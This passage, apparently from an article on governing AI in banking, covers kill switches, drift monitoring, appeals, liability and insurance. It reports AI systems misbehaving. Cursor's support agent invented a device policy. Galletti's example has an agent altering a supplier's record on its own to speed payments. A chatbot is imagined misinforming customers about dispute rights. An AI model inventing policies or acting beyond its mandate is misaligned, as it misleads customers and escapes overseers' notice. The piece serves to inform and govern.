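These controls don't prevent every loss. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up showed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all. Citigroup's hard block stopped $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

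### Kill switches

Turning off a bank's AI can leave the bank short of staff. Suppose the car lender receives 1,000 applications a day and an employee needs 30 minutes for each. If the lender stops the system completely, it needs more than 60 extra employees that day. If it stops only the automatic refusals, about 350 a day, it needs about 23. For this reason, Meghji recommends that a bank first slow the system down, then restrict what it can do, then require human approval, and only then stop it.

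A firm that has cut the relevant staff may have no good fallback. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing an AI voice bot. The union said that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

Somebody also has to decide when to use the switch. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan that specifies who has the authority, what triggers a stop, what replaces the system, and who tells the regulator and customers. Without one, an employee may spend more time finding a senior manager at 2 a.m. than the switch saves.

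It is unclear how many banks are ready for this. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in April which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. Kill-switch protocols got 34% of the answers, and regulatory reporting of AI failures got 38%.

Respondents had to choose one area as the weakest, so these two figures don't show how many banks lack kill switches or failure reporting. American Banker nevertheless added the figures together for a headline saying that 72% of banks lack them. The true share of banks without kill switches could be higher or lower than 34%, because someone whose bank had none could have chosen regulatory reporting, and someone whose bank had a working one could still have chosen it as the weakest area. The survey also counted people, some of whom may work for the same bank.

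Bankers may worry about regulatory reporting because it is hard to tell which AI failures they must report. US banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident, which can include some accidental failures. A day-long crash might clearly qualify, but a system that keeps running while refusing 50 good applicants a day might not.

### Monitoring for drift

A system can also get worse without any update if the cases it receives change, or if similar cases start to turn out differently. This is called drift, and it can make the system's past test results unreliable. For example, a recession might make borrowers with a given score more likely to default.

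Lenders can't wait two years for defaults, so they also monitor signs that appear sooner, such as the refusal rate. Suppose the car lender normally refuses 300 of its 1,000 daily applications. This number varies by about 14 from day to day by chance, so the lender might set an alarm for a rise three times that size.

| | Fast fault | Slow fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals a day | 50 | 5 |
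| Time until the total stands out from chance | 1 day | About 76 days |
| Wrong refusals by then | 50 | About 380 |

The fault that is ten times smaller harms more than seven times as many people. Meghji calls this kind of failure "the quiet disaster", in which a drifting model makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months.

Banks also compare current applicants with those in the original tests. A common measure is the population stability index, which divides applicants into bands and adds up the following for all bands:

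(current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

Suppose 20% of applicants originally had low incomes, 50% had middle incomes and 30% had high incomes. The fast fault moves 5% of all applicants into the low band, so the shares become 25%, 47% and 28%, and the index is about 0.014. Many banks investigate only when the index exceeds 0.1, so they would miss this fault even though it wrongly refuses 50 people a day. The conventional threshold may be suitable for detecting a recession but is far too high for detecting misread payslips.

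Fraud models are especially likely to drift because criminals adapt to them. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 37% of respondents chose fraud models as the detection systems with the greatest risk of drift, false positives or governance problems. The report recommends retesting them whenever their detection rate falls, instead of once a year. Among the risks from AI suppliers, 35% of respondents chose ongoing monitoring and drift detection as the hardest to manage.

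Firms need to monitor an agent's actions as well as its results. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may do something unexpected to reach its goal, and that the resulting problems can be hard to spot and can grow as the agent continues. For example, an agent might change a supplier's record to speed up payments. Every payment that day could still be correct, so only a check of the agent's actions would reveal the change.

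### Appeals and past cases

Customer complaints can reveal a slow fault much sooner than statistical checks can. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants complains, the slow fault leads to about one complaint every two days. The first few may arrive within weeks, even allowing for the time it takes to send refusal letters.

But this helps only if the bank treats a complaint as possible evidence of a wider fault. An employee who corrects the woman's income and approves her loan solves her problem but doesn't fix the software. The bank should record the cause of every successful appeal, and two appeals about weekly payslips should prompt an investigation.

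Appeals also need to be easy to make. The refusal letter should show the income the bank used, because an applicant who is told only "insufficient income" might not realize that the software misread her payslip. The person who hears the appeal should look at the original documents and have the power to change the decision. In the UK, customers who are unhappy with a firm's answer can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

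Once the bank finds a systematic error, it has to look for affected people who didn't complain. After 76 days of the slow fault, it has refused about 23,000 applications, 380 of them because of the fault. Reviewing all 23,000 at $12 each would cost about $280,000. It would be much cheaper to run the corrected software on the stored applications and have people check only those whose result changes. If 600 change, the check would cost $7,200.

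To correct loan decisions made by software that misread applicants' income, a bank must have kept the original payslips and a record of which software version made each decision. It also has to find out when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. It should check approvals as well as refusals, because software that misreads income may also misread debts.

Such a review can grow, as it did at Wells Fargo. In 2018 the bank disclosed that a tool for deciding who qualified for easier mortgage terms had overstated legal fees. Because of this, the bank had wrongly denied or failed to offer new terms to about 625 customers, about 400 of whom lost their homes. A few months later, a wider review raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 homes. The fault dated back to 2010. The tool had made an ordinary calculation error, but an AI system that misread the same fees would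 do the same harm.

The bank initially set aside $8 million for compensation, an average of less than $13,000 for each of the first 625 customers. Compensation paid years later leaves someone who lost a home much worse off than a correct decision would have.

### A student lender and a support bot

Two cases from 2025 show how differently AI failures can end.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest hadn't properly tested its AI underwriting for unfair effects. The model used the average default rate of the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and gave some people inaccurate reasons for refusing them.

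The settlement required Earnest to start testing its models regularly and to strengthen its oversight of them. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The payment doesn't measure what applicants lost, since some may have paid more for another loan or given up on a degree.

The other case involved Cursor, an AI coding tool. In April 2025 a fault kept logging some users out when they switched computers. When one of them asked why, Cursor's AI support agent replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. Other users read about the reply online, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. The company apologised, refunded the user who had asked and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

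Cursor could correct its mistake within hours because a user published the reply. A bank's chatbot might wrongly tell thousands of customers that they have no right to dispute a payment, and none of them would see what it told the others. The bank would have to search the chatbot's past conversations to find the customers it had misinformed.

### Who pays

An AI system can't pay for its own mistakes or be held legally responsible for them under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

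The firm that deals with the customer therefore usually pays first and can then try to recover the money from its supplier or insurer. Suppose a supplier's faulty update costs a bank $5 million in compensation and investigation. The supplier's contract limits its liability to a year's fees ($600,000), and the bank's insurance covers losses above $1 million.

| Who pays | If the policy covers AI errors | If it excludes them |
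| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Insurer | $3.4 million | $0 |
| Bank | $1.0 million | $4.4 million |

The supplier caused the fault but pays only 12% of the cost. Such liability limits are common in software contracts, and a small bank may not be able to negotiate a higher one. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that contracts should at least require suppliers to explain what their models do and to report incidents. Early warning may help the bank more than a higher limit, because the bank can then stop the fault sooner.

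The table assumes that the bank finds and compensates everyone. Customers whose losses nobody discovers bear those losses themselves.

### Payments by customers' agents

Who pays for a mistake is most disputed when the agent belongs to the customer. Some people now give AI assistants their bank passwords, and large US banks have detected such agents in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

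Banks first tried to block outside AI agents. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that in November, Citi, PNC and Citizens went further and told customers they are responsible for what these agents do in their accounts. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. Citi's terms make the customer responsible even if hackers steal the password from the agent, but they don't add this liability for customers who use Citi's own agents.

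It isn't clear that the law allows this. A US customer who promptly reports stolen account access can lose at most $50, according to the CFPB's *Banks’ responsibility for scams*. But Regulation E, which sets out the details, has an exception that wasn't written with software in mind. The regulation generally doesn't protect customers who gave their login to the person who made the payment, unless they had told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

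| What happens | The bank could argue | The customer could argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her agent books a $900 flight instead of a $90 one | She gave the agent her login | She never authorised this purchase |
| A hacker steals her login from the agent's supplier | She shared it against the bank's rules | She never gave it to the hacker |
| The bank's own agent pays a bill twice | Very little | The bank made the error |

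The banks' terms seem weakest in the hacking case. The law behind Regulation E doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it, so if a theft counts as unauthorised, a new clause in the account agreement shouldn't change that. The flight case is harder. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer told it to do, a problem discussed in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If banks had to refund every such purchase, customers would have less reason to choose a reliable agent, and some would falsely blame their agents. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks could unwittingly underwrite the risk of agents' mistakes.

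Banks also have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents, which could move customers' idle money into accounts that pay more interest. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. The banks' safety concerns may still be valid, but this incentive is a reason to examine Citi's exemption for its own agents closely.

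Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions on access. But by early December California was examining whether banks were using the liability terms to shift losses unfairly to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation, for reasons given in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

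A better technical design could settle many of these disputes. If the customer's agent had to show the bank a signed instruction such as "one flight, at most $100", the bank could block the $900 booking. It would then be reasonable to hold the bank responsible for payments outside the instruction and the customer responsible for those within it.

### AI exclusions and AI insurance

Most insurance policies were written before AI agents existed and don't mention them. If such a policy covers a bank's professional mistakes, it may also cover mistakes by the bank's AI, although the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form. (The lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so he has an interest in the market's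 growth, but the co-authors include academics and people from large insurers.)

Silent cover is uncertain for both sides. A bank may discover only after a loss that its insurer disputes the claim. Nearly half of underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had mature governance of autonomous agents.

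Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, so exclusions in professional liability policies matter more to a bank. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a very broad exclusion for professional liability policies. Depending on the wording, an exclusion could apply even if AI played only a small part, such as when an employee relied on an AI summary to refuse a loan.

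Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's. It can pay out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

A policy like this requires a measured error rate, which is useful in itself. But it might not cover a smaller decline. If accuracy fell from 95% to 94%, errors would rise by a fifth, and the firm might get nothing. It also wouldn't cover the errors the system made from the start, since the insurer and the firm both expected those.

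The largest losses are the hardest to insure. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from many policyholders at once. They suggest that insurers exclude losses from these suppliers' failures for now, because such losses are uninsurable. They also think insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars per firm by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. Until then, a bank that lets AI act alone has to keep its caps low enough that it can absorb the loss from a shared fault itself.
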